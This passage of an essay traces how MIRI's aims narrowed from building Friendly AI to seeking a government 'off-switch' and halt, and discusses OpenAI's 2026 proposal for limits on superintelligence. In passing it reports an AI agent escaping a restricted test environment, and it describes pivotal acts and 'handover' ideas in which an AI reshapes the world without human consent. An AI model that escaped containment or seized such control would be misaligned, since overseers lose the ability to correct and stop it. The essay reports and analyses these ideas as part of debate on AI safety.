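Yudkowsky also wrote, "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Taken literally, this is a far lower standard, because an AI that was certain to kill seven billion people would meet it if anyone survived. He moved freely between the two standards because he thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making extinction less than certain. He expected that anyone who could do that could get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

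Eliezer Yudkowsky's threshold for success required the AI to complete a decisive piece of engineering, not merely to be safe. A sponge is perfectly safe, he pointed out, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He therefore argued that the first AI had to perform a "pivotal act" that kept the others from building a dangerous machine. His example was burning every GPU, the type of chip that companies use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only to show roughly how much power such an act would require.

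In a pivotal act, as in the Sysop's sweep of the Earth, a machine changes the whole world before most people have agreed to it. The Sysop would have stayed to enforce the peace, whereas an AI that burned the GPUs could stop afterwards. Hibbard had asked what governments were supposed to do in the meantime, and his question applies to both.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic mainly because people would have to succeed on the first try that mattered. As an invented example, a team that has to get ten things right, with a 90% chance on each, will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Ordinary engineers would find the faults and try again, but a team whose mistake kills everyone cannot. Tests on weaker systems might help, though he thought many faults would appear only in an AI that was already dangerous.

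He considered two kinds of design, the first being an AI that wanted exactly what an improved humanity would want. Such an AI could safely act without human control, but he thought human values were far too complicated to teach on the first try. The second was a corrigible AI, one that would let people correct it or shut it down, which seemed less hopeless to him but still lethally difficult. He reported that MIRI's researchers had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to cause it.

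He insisted that none of this was impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### The turn to governments

In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities from research to policy and public communication, and it announced the change the following January. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky had written that people could not simply decide against building such AI, because the chips were everywhere and restraint by the leading companies would only buy time. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, which was close to what MIRI was now asking for.

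MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024) called for an "off-switch", meaning the rules and equipment governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects. Governments would identify the companies and laboratories doing the work, track AI chips, and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown. The stated aim was for humanity to "survive this dangerous period".

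These controls resemble those in Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation, but Hibbard wanted governments to supervise the building of superintelligence, while MIRI wanted them to prevent it. MIRI's governance researchers compared four possible futures, including one much like today's and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every future except the one with an off-switch followed by a halt.

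MIRI gave its reasons in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), first published on its website that February. *The Problem* argued that AI would not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would probably pursue goals, and that those goals would probably be wrong. MIRI expected human extinction if anyone built a superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments acted aggressively and soon.

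*Creating Friendly AI* had described the possible good and harm as equally large, but *The Problem* warned against treating them as equally likely. Bensinger and colleagues argued that even if people cannot predict what a superintelligence would do, most of the goals it could have would leave no room for human life. This is a reason to worry if training selects goals more or less blindly, but less so if training favours goals that suit people. Yudkowsky's critics dispute how far training does this.

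### Whether the authors gave up the old vision

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide readership in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes its three parts: the case that AI is dangerous, a story about how a disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do. None is devoted to a good future.

*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, introduces "a long list of hopes and copes" about how superintelligence might benefit humanity despite the problems the book describes. It also lists questions that the book answers, including whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help everybody flourish, and whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful end for humanity. The book rejects both ideas, although Yudkowsky had believed the first in 1996 and had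 been willing to accept the second in 1998.

In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares recalled that MIRI was the first organised group to warn that it might be hard to make superintelligences help humanity. The passage does not mention that MIRI itself had originally intended to build a superintelligence soon.

These writings do not abandon the old hope, though. Their forecasts of extinction apply to current methods, and "AGI Ruin" describes an imaginary textbook that would let people build an aligned superintelligence within months. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that it wanted people to build them once they knew how to do it safely. The website's essay on losing the future treats a universe without happiness or consciousness as a loss in itself, on top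 of the deaths of everyone alive.

They still hold the vision in outline but think present methods cannot achieve it. They have dropped most of the detail, including the equal shares of the Solar System and the target date of 2010. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI before anyone enhanced human minds, but the book suggests making people more intelligent first, during the halt, so that they might become able to solve the problem.

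The wish for endless life also remained strong in the wider community. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay by one of its members, describes the LessWrong forum as "driven by the age-old quest to defeat death". For someone with that goal, a halt has a drawback even if it prevents extinction, because people who might have lived to see ageing cured will die while it lasts.

Survival may also be too modest a goal. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers a world that has an 80% chance of surviving and whose future, if it survives, would be 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best possible future (0.2 × 0.1), while making the future after survival as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

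The comparison changes under MIRI's estimate of the danger. If the chance of survival is only 10% and the future is still 10% as good as it could be, completely preventing extinction or completely fixing the future would each add 9% of the best possible value. If survivors would achieve half of that value without further help, preventing extinction adds 45% and improving the future adds only 5%. MIRI's concentration on survival therefore makes sense if extinction is very likely and survivors would probably manage fairly well by themselves.

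### Why the aim narrowed

The simplest explanation for the change is that MIRI's researchers came to think the problem was much harder. In 2001 the Institute had estimated that making an AI Friendly would take a small fraction of the effort needed to build one. By 2022 Yudkowsky could cite a specific failure, the lack of a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown. MIRI's admission that its main research programme had not worked is also more believable because an organisation has little to gain from announcing this. But the explanation cannot fully account for why the 2014 agenda did not describe a good future, since MIRI still thought useful progress was possible then.

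A wish to be taken seriously fits that period better. The Institute had already written soberly for sceptical readers in 2010, and Karnofsky's 2012 criticism gave it another reason to seek outside experts' approval. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on the effective altruism forum, Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda mainly for technical readers, including AI scientists. They later changed its title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, dropping the word "superintelligence". The change may reflect a wish to be taken seriously, or they may have thought the new title described the work better.

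Yudkowsky does not seem to have had the same wish to look respectable when he wrote "AGI Ruin". He illustrated the danger with microscopic machines that enter everyone's bloodstream and kill all of humanity within one second. If respectability had been his main concern, he would have chosen another example, and probably a milder title for the 2025 book.

MIRI's audience also changed. MIRI's *Take Action* explains that the organisation is helping policymakers understand the danger, and that policymakers will pay more attention if the public demands it. Scott Alexander thought the general public needed another introduction to the subject because 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it. These readers can understand a warning about extinction without first accepting that a computer could host a person. Governments that disagree about nearly everything else may also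 agree that they want to keep their citizens alive.

The new audience helps explain why the book and the briefing contain so little about the good future. It does not explain the low threshold, because Yudkowsky set that in "AGI Ruin", which he wrote for readers who already knew the basic arguments. Many of them had read his accounts of apotheosis and fun theory, so he had no need to hide such hopes from them. The revised estimate of difficulty is therefore the best explanation for the low threshold, while the desire for credibility and the change of audience better explain the silence about what might follow.

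A more hostile account, Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, finds little real change. It notes that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky expected the Institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", and it presents his later warnings as another prophecy of an imminent end. The failed date is a good reason to distrust his timing, but it doesn't explain why he stopped expecting superintelligence to go well.

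### OpenAI's proposal to keep people in control

The companies building AI wrote more about the good future as MIRI wrote less about it. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, envisioned "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though he added that nobody could guarantee it. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

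Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant giving up humanity's control of its future.

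They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

Perplexity is an awkward measure of how far an AI exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than humans, when those models could do very few human jobs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are also hard to compare between companies and miss what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI wanted the test for passing the first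 limit to focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. By the reasoning in "AGI Ruin", a limit that some developers ignore only delays the danger. OpenAI gave a related reason for wanting shared rules. It had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent got out of a restricted test environment, and it said the pause had put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

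The proposal differs from the 2001 plan even in the best case. Under that plan, a Friendly superintelligence would take power and decide for itself whether the world needed a Sysop, and its good values would make it safe to obey. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if people could not understand it, and counted this as a reason not to build it. They also said society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

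People may want to keep control because they can't be sure the machine's values are good, or because they want to govern themselves even if the machine would do it better. In his later writings, Yudkowsky accepts only the first reason. He thought it unworkable to build, on the first try, an AI that needed no human control, but he still described such an AI as safe if it truly wanted what humanity would want. Gordon Worley and the other critics of the Sysop had given the second reason in 2001. Altman and Brockman's phrase about humanity's control of its own future covers both reasons.

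The 2001 idea still has supporters, who now call it "handover". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argued on 5 December that it was mainstream among effective altruists and influential at Anthropic. Amodei had rejected it the week before, for both himself and the company. Williams cited an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of people working on AI safety favour handing control to an AI, and reported that the public strongly opposes it.
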